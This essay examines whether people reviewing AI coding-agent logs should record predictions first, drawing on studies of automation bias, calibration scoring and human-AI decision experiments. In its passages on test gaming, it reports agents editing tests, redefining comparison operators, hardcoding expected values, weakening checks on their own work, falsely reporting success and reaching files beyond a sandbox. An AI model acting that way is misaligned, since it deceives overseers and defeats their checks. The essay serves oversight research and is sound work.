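# Should human overseers commit to predictions before reviewing AI model outputs?

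## What overseers would commit to, and which errors it is meant to prevent

Companies that build or use AI models employ overseers to check what those models do. Overseers include reviewers, who read a model's work before anyone relies on it; red-teamers, who attack a model to provoke failures; and evaluators, who run a fixed set of tests and report how often the model passes. Overseers usually see the model's output first and then form a view of it. They could instead record what they expect, then read the output and compare the two. It is an open question whether overseers who do this state more accurate probabilities and catch more anomalies, meaning model behaviour that departs from what people intended or expected and that an overseer ought to notice.

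Suppose a test in a software company's billing code has started to fail because it expects an invoice total of 90.00 and the code returns 89.99. The company has given the repair to an AI coding agent, a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands without a person approving each step. The agent has finished, and a reviewer is about to check its log, which runs to several hundred steps and ends with the agent's summary of its work.

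Reviewers usually open the log, read as much of it as time allows, and decide whether to accept the change. Under the proposed procedure, the reviewer first writes a short prediction from the task description alone and locks it, then reads the log, compares it with the prediction, and scores the result. The lock keeps the reviewer from adjusting the prediction after reading the log. A web form that releases the log only after the reviewer submits the prediction would be enough.

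Failing tests are a good example because coding agents sometimes cheat on them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested agents on tasks in which the test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of one set of these tasks. The research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). In 1.9% of the sessions drawn from a public dataset, it found severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission.

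### Three possible commitments

The billing reviewer could write down three quite different things.

One thing overseers could commit to is a first answer, their own solution to the task. For a rounding bug, a reviewer might write, "Add up the line items unrounded and round once at the end. One line changes in the totals function, and no test needs to change." Researchers who study how people use AI advice count this among cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before relying on a machine. The example in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) is deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation. A reviewer may know exactly how to fix the bug but have no idea what the agent will do about it, so a first answer is not a prediction of the agent's behavior.

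A behaviour forecast gives the probability that the agent will do a particular thing, such as "2% that it edits the test itself." A reviewer who could not fix the bug can still make one. Defining the event precisely is hard but important, because published rates vary widely with the definition of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during training in a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials in about 0.06% of episodes. Automated classifiers flagged attempts far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes across recent Claude models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a review of 731 benchmark runs by Claude Opus 4.8, in which the software company Cursor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from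 retrieving a known fix.

None of these numbers is the chance that an agent edits a billing test, which also depends on the agent's instructions. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. Rogero finds mixed evidence on how capability relates to cheating, so the reviewer can't assume that a newer model behaves better or worse. For the billing log, 2% is therefore a defensible guess, but only a guess. The reviewer can still word the prediction precisely enough that two people reading the log would agree on whether the event happened.

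A flag rule states what the reviewer will do, for example "Any change to a test file gets a second reader." The reviewer doesn't have to write a solution or estimate a probability, and software can apply the rule. But it catches only the kinds of cheating it covers. Zhong and colleagues found four: editing the tests, redefining the comparison operator so that it always returns true, counting calls to return different results for the same input, and writing special code for the exact case in the test. On one set of tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests, in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, each in more than 14% of cases. A rule about test files would have flagged most of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but missed much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3. In the billing example, the agent could leave the test alone and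 add a line that returns 90.00 for the invoice being tested.

Evidence about one of these commitments is easily mistaken for evidence about another. If doctors made fewer mistakes after writing their own diagnosis before seeing a computer's, that would support first answers, but it wouldn't show whether writing "2%" on a form helps the billing reviewer.

### Which commitment suits which overseer

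First answers and flag rules are most useful to reviewers, who judge one piece of work at a time and could often have done it themselves. But a reviewer who solves every task loses much of the time the agent saved, and on large jobs a full first answer isn't feasible. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, notes that agents now produce more code than any developer can meaningfully review. It measures the gap between agents' scores on tests they can see and their scores on tests held back from them. The upper end of that gap grew by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. An independent check therefore matters most on large jobs, where the reviewer's own solution is hardest to write, so reviewers may have to sketch the main design choices instead.

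A red-teamer would most naturally commit to a forecast of the model's behaviour, such as "30% that this message gets the agent to delete the failing assertion" (the line of a test that states the expected result). Writing their own fix for the billing bug would help little, because the red-teamer is looking for failures. A list of forecasts, one for each attack, would show whether the red-teamer understands the model or is only trying things until something works.

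Evaluators measure rates over many runs, so they can forecast the rate and add a rule for flagging results that need a closer look. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, describes a formal version. Someone, such as a company's evaluation team, sees the results of an initial set of tests and predicts the model's results on a separate set without running it. A judge then grades the predictions. Chan reasons that a team that cannot predict further test results probably cannot predict real-world behaviour either. If a developer's yes-or-no predictions were right only about half the time, a regulator might ask for more testing before release. Chan is unsure that the exercise is worth the effort. Running a wider range of tests without predictions might give as much reassurance, and if everybody predicts badly, grading individual teams reveals little.

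### The errors the practice targets

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. Suppose the agent changes the expected total in the test to 89.99 and explains in its closing message that the old figure was a mistake. A reviewer who accepts this, although the specification clearly gives 90.00, makes an error of commission. If the agent does not mention the test in its message and the reviewer therefore never looks at it, the reviewer makes an error of omission.

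The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. Article 14 of the EU AI Act already obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of this problem, which it calls automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it is the only psychological bias the Act names. A procedure would be a stronger safeguard than awareness, and recording a prediction before review is one candidate.

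Reviewers can err by accepting wrong AI output (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct output (under-reliance). A reviewer who became suspicious of everything would accept less wrong output but reject more correct output.

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that is usually right. A complacent reviewer misses errors mainly by not looking at the evidence, rather than by weighing it badly. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and linked complacency to periods when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, which would be the case for a reviewer with forty logs in the queue. Coding agents are usually right about their own work. Anthropic's classifier, which flags only clear-cut cases, found that Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted its actions in 0.18% of training episodes on a set of environments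 shared with earlier models. Transluce found severe misstatements of success in 1.8% of the real sessions it examined. A reviewer could therefore believe every closing message for weeks without any harm resulting.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to believe that one had expected it. Psychologists have documented it in many settings. A reviewer who learns from the billing log that an agent deleted an assertion may sincerely remember having doubted the agent, and so see no reason to revise their view of it. If the reviewer had locked in a prediction of a 2% chance of such a deletion before opening the log, that record would contradict the memory.

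A reviewer is poorly calibrated when the probabilities they state don't match how often the events happen. For example, they might say "almost never" about something that appears in one log out of ten. Most reviewers don't state probabilities, so neither they nor anyone else can tell how well calibrated they are.

### Noticing, judging and learning

Catching an anomaly takes several steps, and a procedure could help with one but not the others. An incident in Anthropic's system card illustrates this. An outside partner was testing Claude Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, from which the model could send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. The partner noticed, searched further, and found that the earlier model Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation.

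After noticing the incident, people still had to judge how serious it was. The partner classed it as a borderline case rather than a severe breach, and Anthropic rated its severity as low, partly because the models had not tried to hide what they did. The partner also closed the hole in the sandbox, but this fix does not show whether the people involved have learned to expect the next model to try something similar in a different sandbox.

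The billing log raises the same issues on a smaller scale. The reviewer may scroll past the edited test, or may see the edit and misjudge it, because some edits to tests are legitimate. Transluce instructs its automated judge to check whether the test keeps its "discriminating power", its ability to tell working code from broken code. By that standard, adding a required field that the test data lacked is a repair, while deleting the assertion that failed is gaming. Even with several pages of such instructions, Transluce needed a "tough call" label for sessions on which repeated judgements would split about evenly. A flag rule would help with noticing by sending both kinds of edit to a second reader, who would still have to judge them.

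A reviewer can catch a problem and still fail to learn from it. One reviewer might spot a deleted assertion and reject the change, but keep predicting a 2% chance of such deletions in later logs even though they keep turning up. Another might overreact and raise the estimate to 40% because of one bad afternoon. Lessons also go out of date. Anthropic missed some of the ways to cheat in its computer-use training environments partly because it had checked those environments with older, less capable models, which could not find them.

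### How to keep score

Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. If the reviewer gives an event a 2% chance in each of a hundred logs, it should happen about twice. Neither a single occurrence nor a short run without any shows whether the 2% is right. Even if it is, a hundred logs will contain no such event about 13% of the time. Forecasts about rare misbehaviour therefore take a long time to check.

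The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose the reviewer made three forecasts about the billing log, and the agent did edit the test.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
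| The agent edits a test file | 0.02 | 1 | 0.9604 |
| The closing message says that all tests pass | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| The agent changes more than one source file | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |

The three differences add up to 1.0604, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.353. The reviewer would have done better on this log by writing 50% every time, which expresses no view either way and would have scored 0.25. If the agent had left the test alone, the same forecasts would have scored 0.033, which shows how much a single confident miss can raise the score on a short record.

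The formula penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, which overseers may not want. Chan notes that when a company is deciding whether to release a model, underestimating what it can do may be worse than overestimating it. But Chan also notes that heavier penalties for underestimates would tempt forecasters to exaggerate.

A well-calibrated reviewer may still be unable to detect anomalies. If 2% of logs contain an edited test, a reviewer who predicts a 2% chance for every log is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which logs contain one. Two other rates measure detection. The hit rate is the share of real anomalies that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the overseer flags. If 20 of 1,000 logs contain a real anomaly, which is close to Transluce's rate for severe monitor evasion, a reviewer who flags 15 of the 20 has a hit rate of 75%.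 If the same reviewer also flags 49 of the 980 normal logs, the false-alarm rate is only 5%, but fewer than one in four of the flagged logs (15 of 64) contain a real anomaly.

Hit rates and false-alarm rates should be considered together, because anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging every log. Zhong and colleagues report that AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating attempts on their simpler tasks and 42% to 65% on the more complex ones. Those are hit rates, and a company choosing a monitor would also need to know how often it flagged honest work. Any claim that recording predictions helps people catch more problems should also include both rates, because it may only have led them to flag more logs overall.

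Few researchers have measured these effects by comparing people who record a prediction before reading AI logs with people who don't. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as answering questions with AI advice, guessing before a lesson, forecasting political events or monitoring automated equipment. How far a result applies to the billing reviewer depends on what the participants committed to and whether the experimenters measured noticing, judging or learning.

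## How a recorded prediction could help, in theory, and where it cannot

Writing a prediction before opening the log could help the billing reviewer in four ways. The reviewer would form a view before the agent's output could influence it, and would have a record of what they had expected, unaltered by hindsight. An event the reviewer had rated improbable would stand out in the log. Over many logs, scoring the predictions would show how accurate the reviewer's probabilities were. First answers, behaviour forecasts and flag rules offer these benefits to different degrees, and writing a prediction down can also make a review worse.

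### Independence

A reviewer who reads the agent's closing message first starts from the agent's account of the problem, and may come to favour it before working anything out. If the reviewer writes down an answer before reading the message, the message can't influence that answer, and a formula can later combine it with the agent's answer.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tested something close to this on 101 college students. The students had the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Before answering, each student learned the answers of three supposed fellow participants, who all gave the same wrong answer on two-thirds of the trials. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and saw the others' answers only as lights on a panel. Over 36 judgements, students who wrote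 nothing down averaged 5.92 errors in the group's direction. Students who wrote their own answer on an erasable pad before seeing the others' answers, and wiped it after each trial, averaged 3.90. Those who wrote it on unsigned paper that nobody would collect averaged 1.37.

Writing a private note that soon disappeared cut copied errors by about a third, and writing a lasting one cut them by more than three-quarters. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students with paper felt as if other people could see what they had written. The groups were small, with 11 to 13 students each. The experimenters also counted errors only where the group was wrong, so students could only gain by sticking to their own answers. A reviewer who does the same with an agent that is usually right will sometimes reject correct work.

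A behaviour forecast offers less of this protection, because a reviewer who has written "2% that it edits the test" still has no opinion of their own about whether the total should be 90.00 or 89.99.

### A fixed record

In preregistration, scientists record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see any data. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* recommends it as a remedy for hindsight bias and forgetting, and adds that written hypotheses make it harder for scientists to ignore their failures.

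Some AI researchers already work this way. For *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, the researchers wrote their predictions in dated files before each round of work. They also printed each file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They predicted that one monitoring program would miss at most 10% of failures in the video game Kangaroo. It missed 4 of 34, or 12%, and they reported the prediction as failed, though one fewer miss would have made it correct. Without a written record, they could easily have called 12% about what they expected.

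A record of predictions is useful only if it is complete. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) registered 11 forecasts about AI models that companies had yet to release, and promised to report every outcome. But it registered them internally, without an outside registry, so readers have to trust that the list is complete. An employer relying on reviewers' forecasts would need to store them where the reviewers couldn't delete those that proved wrong.

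A fixed record can help with all three commitments. For example, a reviewer who has written down a flag rule can't find an edited test and then decide that this sort of edit never needed a second reader.

### Surprise

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. The simplest to apply to a forecast is Shannon surprise, which comes from information theory and depends only on the probability that the observer gave to what then happened:

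surprise in bits = −log₂(stated probability)

An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. UMSL's *Examples of Surprisal* lists 1 bit for correctly calling a coin toss, 3 bits for getting three heads from three coins, and about 24 bits for winning a lottery. If the billing reviewer gave a 2% chance that the agent would edit the test, the surprisal is 5.6 bits if the agent edited it and only 0.03 bits if it didn't.

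According to *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding*, a review of psychological research, an unexpected event interrupts what a person is thinking about and shifts their attention to its cause. That interruption could help a reviewer who is skimming several hundred steps, but only if they see the event. A recorded forecast may help a little with seeing it, since the forecast names something to look for.

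The number of bits is also an imperfect guide to what people find surprising. Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that an observation is surprising when it undermines a person's model of the situation. Any exact sequence of ten coin tosses carries 10 bits, but ten heads in a row make people suspect the coin is biased. The exact sequence of steps in any agent log is also very improbable, so the reviewer has to choose in advance the few events that would matter.

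*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) makes a related criticism, that Shannon surprise measures how improbable an event was and not how much the observer learns from it. Suppose one reviewer bases the 2% on 1,000 earlier logs, 20 of which contained edited tests. One more edit should raise that estimate to only about 2.1%. If another reviewer guessed 2% and gives the guess as much weight as ten logs, one edit should raise the estimate to about 11%. The Shannon surprise is 5.6 bits in both cases.

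A company could still use surprise to decide which events go to a second reader. With a threshold of 5 bits, the rule would flag any event that the reviewer had given a chance of about 3% or less. How well the rule works depends on the reviewer's calibration, as these invented cases show.

| Event | Stated probability | True rate | Surprise | Result over 100 logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits a test | 2% | 2% | 5.6 bits | About 2 flags, all for edits |
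| Agent changes more than one source file | 2% | 20% | 5.6 bits | About 20 flags, mostly for harmless changes |
| Agent edits a test | 10% | 2% | 3.3 bits | No flags, and about 2 edits pass |
| Agent edits a test | 30% | 30% | 1.7 bits | No flags, and about 30 edits pass |

The reviewer who overestimates the risk of edited tests gets no flag when a test has been edited. The reviewer in the last row is perfectly calibrated but also gets no flags, because the misbehaviour is common. Surprise measures how unexpected an event is, not how serious it is. A surprise threshold therefore needs a second rule that lists serious events and flags them whatever their probability.

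### Scored feedback

People tend to be overconfident. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, but those odds imply 99%. A 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration helped only somewhat. Those who heard it still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of the questions, and were right on 83% of those.

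Repeated scores would show reviewers their own overconfidence, whereas a lecture covers overconfidence in general. A reviewer who predicts 2% on every form and then finds edited tests in 6% of the logs has good reason to predict a higher number next month.

However, the reviewer usually decides what happened. If they scroll past the edited test, they will record that the agent left the tests alone, and the squared difference for the 2% forecast will be 0.0004 instead of 0.9604. A reviewer who missed every edit would look like an excellent forecaster. Scores can only help correct reviewers if someone else thoroughly checks at least a sample of the logs.

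### Outcomes that nobody listed

Suppose the reviewer's form covers three events: the agent edits a test, changes more than one source file, and reports that all tests pass. The agent instead redefines the comparison operator so that 89.99 counts as equal to 90.00. The reviewer never gave a probability for this, so the formula has no input and the threshold produces no flag. The reviewer may still spot the change and find it alarming, but the forecast won't have helped.

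Decision theorists distinguish events a person thinks unlikely from events the person has never thought of. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) imagines a patient who has assigned probabilities to diseases A, B and C. A doctor then tells him that C has two forms and that he doesn't have one of them. Ordinary Bayesian updating revises probabilities a person already holds, but this patient held none for the separate forms. Piermont proposes extending the rule so that the patient first divides C's probability between the two forms and then updates as usual. The billing reviewer faces the same problem after giving 2% to "edits the test" and then finding that some edits are honest repairs and others are cheating.

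Assigning 0% to everything else would not solve the problem. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) points out that a theory with a fixed, finite list of possible states has no room for a completely unexpected event, and that a probability of zero does not represent unawareness. Someone who gives an event 0% has thought about it and is sure it won't happen.

A more promising remedy is to add a line for "something else" and reserve some probability for it. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that a person can hold coherent beliefs about meeting something new without being able to name it. The oldest rule for doing so is probably Augustus De Morgan's, from 1838. After T observations, it gives a probability of 1/(T + 1) that the next one will be of a new kind. A reviewer who had sorted 99 cases of cheating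 by method would give a 1% chance that the hundredth used a new method. A more general rule also takes account of how many kinds, k, have turned up so far:

probability of a new kind = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

Here θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start, and α reflects how much each past novelty makes them expect another. De Morgan's rule is the case where θ is 1 and α is 0. If α is 0.5 instead, and the 99 cases included ten different methods, the probability of a new method rises to 6%.

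Schipper's rules assume that each observation is produced in much the same way as the last. That assumption fails when a company switches to a new model or gives its agents new tools, which is probably when new kinds of misbehaviour are most likely. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines rival theories to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, has a similar problem. The paper discusses reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X", but it is unclear how much to reserve or what such a theory would predict.

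People are also bad at filling in the "something else" line. In an earlier experiment by Slovic and colleagues, students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated what share of failures each reason caused. Those who saw the full diagram, with six named categories, put 7.8% under "all other problems". A second group saw only three of the six categories, so their figure for "other" should have been 46.8%, but it was only twice the first group's. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing categories. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, however, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they too adjusted too little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and found that a major one is that unlisted causes don't come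 to mind.

The billing reviewer's figure for "something else" will therefore probably be too low. A low figure raises the surprise when an unlisted trick turns up, from 4.1 bits if the reviewer gave "something else" 6% to 6.6 bits if they gave it 1%. But it harms the search, because a reviewer who thinks the list covers nearly everything has little reason to look beyond it. A company could do more by giving reviewers a list of every cheating method found so far and adding to it after each incident.

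### How a prediction could make a review worse

Reviewers may become attached to the predictions they record. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) analysed experiments in which people estimated the average of a stream of moving dots or numbers. Halfway through each trial, they either judged the evidence so far or only pressed a button. Making a judgement left people less sensitive to the evidence that followed, but pressing a button did not.

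Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people doing a similar task. After a midway judgement, evidence that contradicted it influenced the final answer less than evidence that agreed with it, even though the brain encoded the contradicting evidence precisely. The effect was stronger after people's own choices than after a hint from the experimenters. Likewise, a reviewer who had predicted an honest fix might notice a deleted assertion but dismiss it as a tidy-up.

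In both experiments, however, people chose between two categories after seeing half the evidence. A forecaster who writes "2%" hasn't seen any of the log and has allowed that the event could happen, so the pull may be weaker. First answers seem more susceptible to it. The stubbornness that kept Deutsch and Gerard's students from following a mistaken group may be part of the same effect.

A prediction can also narrow the search to the thing predicted. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other revealed a picture of a gorilla. Some students received three hypotheses to test, while others were asked only what they concluded. The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for the students without hypotheses, though the sample was only 33 students.

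*The data-hypothesis relationship* objects that finding an irrelevant gorilla has little to do with scientific insight, and compares it to a meteorologist missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. A companion piece, *Data bias*, holds that nothing in a set of data is surprising without a hypothesis to compare it with. The objection about irrelevance matters less for overseers, whose job includes noticing odd things that nobody asked about. A bigger weakness of the experiment is that students could test the three hypotheses without plotting anything, so the extra work may have kept them from plotting the data. Still, Yanai and Lercher also asked the students with hypotheses whether they could conclude anything else from the data, much like a "something else" line on a form, and those students still found the gorilla less often than the students without hypotheses.

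Finally, forecasting may become routine. After two hundred logs, a busy reviewer may type 2% without reading the task description, with little effect on their Brier score. If 2% of logs contain an edited test, a reviewer who always writes 2% can expect a score of 0.0196. Suppose a more careful colleague can tell that all the edits will fall in a certain fifth of the logs, and writes 10% for those and 0% for the rest. Despite this real skill, the colleague's expected score is 0.0180, which is hardly any better. A manager would learn more by checking whether a reviewer's forecasts vary from one task to the next.

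### What a minute per log would buy

Forecasts also take time, and how much depends on where overseers use them. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 logs, 10 of which contain a problem. Its reviewers catch half the problems, and making a one-minute forecast before reading each log would raise that to 70%. The company could ask for forecasts on every log or only on the 100 that look riskiest, which contain 5 of the 10 problems.

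| | All 1,000 logs | The 100 riskiest logs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems present | 10 | 5 |
| Expected catches without forecasts | 5 | 2.5 |
| Expected catches with forecasts | 7 | 3.5 |
| Extra catches | 2 | 1 |
| Time spent forecasting | 1,000 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Forecasting time per extra catch | 500 minutes | 100 minutes |

Once the company has covered the riskiest logs, extending the procedure to the other 900 would take 900 minutes and catch one more problem. That could be worthwhile if a missed problem meant wrong invoices for thousands of customers, but not if it meant an untidy line of code. The company can save this time only if it can tell which logs are risky before anyone reads them.

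False alarms would add to the reviewers' work. If forecasting made reviewers warier and raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%, they would flag about 20 more of the 990 normal logs. At ten minutes per second reading, those flags would take another 200 minutes. On the 100 riskiest logs, the same increase would add about 2 flags and 20 minutes.

The company could instead have reviewers spend the forecasting time reading the logs. If they caught 70% of the problems by reading each log for one more minute, the forecasts would have added nothing. A fair test of forecasting would therefore have to give the comparison group the same extra minute.

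## Experiments in which people answer before seeing the AI's answer

In most of the direct experiments on committing before seeing an AI's output, people commit to their own first answer. Typically, one group answers, sees the AI's recommendation and then decides again, while another group sees the recommendation from the start. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can count both over-reliance and under-reliance. They can also compare the groups' final decisions, which matter more to an employer than the answers people gave before seeing the recommendation.

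### Choosing what to take off the plate

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate. The analysis covered 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

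Some participants worked without AI, and some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Three other designs were meant to make people think first. In the "update" design, people chose an ingredient, saw the suggestion and could then change their choice. In the "wait" design, they looked at the meal for 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. In the "on demand" design, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

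| Share choosing the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Three designs that force thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices, though people with no AI did much better. People followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% of the time when they saw it immediately.

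Overall accuracy was the same with and without forcing. Judging from the averages, people in the forcing designs chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% without forcing. This small loss offset the large gain when the AI was wrong, because the AI was right about most of the meals.

The 27% is also an average over three designs, and only "update" asks for a first answer. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but each participant used only two of the experiment's nine designs, so few people tried each one. A 30-second pause may have helped as much as committing to an answer. The experiment supports making people stop and think, but it doesn't show whether they need to record an answer first.

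People who enjoy mental effort gained more than those who enjoy it less. On the harder measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, they improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. The others went from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. A company that introduced such a step could expect some reviewers to complain, and those who complained most would perhaps benefit least.

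### Judging a defendant

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, isolated the effect of whether people judge before or after seeing the AI's answer. They modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or modify it.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the opposite of the right one in the third.

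Every participant made two decisions per case. One group first confirmed or modified the AI's verdict, then gave their own judgement with the verdict off the screen. The other group made the two decisions in the reverse order. The results for the third case, where the AI was wrong, were as follows.

| Share who were right when the AI was wrong | Own judgement first | AI's verdict first |
|---|---|---|
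| Own judgement, verdict off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision with the verdict on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The first row shows how much a wrong AI verdict harms the judgment of people who have seen it. It can't show that answering first protects anyone, because the people who scored 66.2% had not yet seen the verdict.

The second row is the relevant test. After the first group saw the wrong verdict, their accuracy fell by 23 percentage points, and the remaining gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Comparing each group's last decision (43.2% and 36.8%) gives no stronger evidence of a difference. Citing only the 66.2% and the 36.8% therefore considerably overstates the benefit of answering first.

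Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong verdict, while 32 ended with the right one and the other 32 chose "medium". Many seem to have treated the AI's verdict as a second opinion and settled on an answer between it and their own. In the billing example, a reviewer who was sure the total should be 90.00 might read the agent's confident explanation of 89.99 and approve the change with a comment, which would still let the error through.

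Judging first also had a disadvantage in the first experiment. In the two cases where the AI was right, 35.1% of those who judged first got both right on their own, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen the AI's verdicts. As with the AI's wrong verdict, this compares people who had the AI's help with people who did not.

The second experiment was larger and preregistered. It had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of them with wrong AI verdicts, and the evidence was clearer than in the first experiment. People rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the AI's verdict was guilty, the average rating was 18.1 among people who had not seen the verdict and 28.2 among those who had. Wrong advice again distorted people's judgement, but this time right advice did not reliably improve it.

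After seeing the AI's verdict, 31.3% of the people who had judged first were right in all three of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the verdict before judging. In both experiments, people's first answers were better when they gave them without seeing the AI's answer, but most of this advantage disappeared when the same people decided again after seeing it.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle any conflict. This would use the person's first answer before they could change it to match the AI's. In the first experiment, at least 49 of the 74 first judgements conflicted with the AI's wrong verdict, but only 32 of the final judgements were right. However, 48 of the 74 people also disagreed with the AI on at least one of the two cases it got right. Sending every conflict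 to a third party would therefore have caught more of the AI's errors but also produced many false alarms. Other experiments test whether a formula could combine the two answers better than a person does.

### Advice only after a disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried several ways of delaying the AI's advice in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs, making it much more reliable than the AIs in the other experiments.

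In the first experiment, 80 people either always saw the model's answer or could ask for it by pressing a key. People given the choice asked for it on 27% of the face pairs. In the second, 77 people always saw the answer and could ask for the model's similarity score for the two faces. Neither arrangement changed overall accuracy. When the model was right, people in the first experiment did slightly better if they always saw its answer, because those who didn't ask missed correct advice. Neither experiment required people to record their own answer before seeing the model's.

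The third experiment did require an initial answer, in one of its three conditions. Its 86 participants each judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the model's answer in view, and 40 by answering first. In that last condition, they saw the model's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answer. The percentages below are shares of all decisions in each condition.

| | Model's answer always in view | Own answer first |
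|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer from the model | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the model without seeing its answer | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| Rejected a correct answer from the model | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Final answer correct | 92.30% | 93.17% |

Over-reliance fell by more than half, but overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two conditions. People who answered first also ended up wrong more often on the pairs that the model got wrong (97 errors in 258 decisions, compared with 73 when the model's answer was always in view), and this difference was statistically significant.

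People who answered first could go wrong in that answer or when revising it after seeing the model's. In 66 of their 97 errors, the person made the same mistake as the model, so the screen showed no contradiction and the mistake stood. In the other 31, the person was right at first but switched after seeing the model's wrong answer. When the model's answer was always in view, people made 73 errors, only slightly more than the 66 made unaided, so in this task there was little over-reliance for a first answer to prevent.

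Whether delaying the AI's advice increases under-reliance depends on how under-reliance is measured. Kokje and colleagues conclude that the delay reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. When people first answered wrongly and the model then correctly disagreed, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time. When the model's answer was always in view, people rejected only about 6% of its correct answers. But the 41% covers only pairs that people had already got wrong, which were probably the harder ones. As a share of all decisions, rejections of correct advice fell from 5.58% to 4.01% when advice was delayed, as the table shows. Some people who had committed to a wrong answer therefore did reject advice that would have corrected it, but this did not lower accuracy across the whole task.

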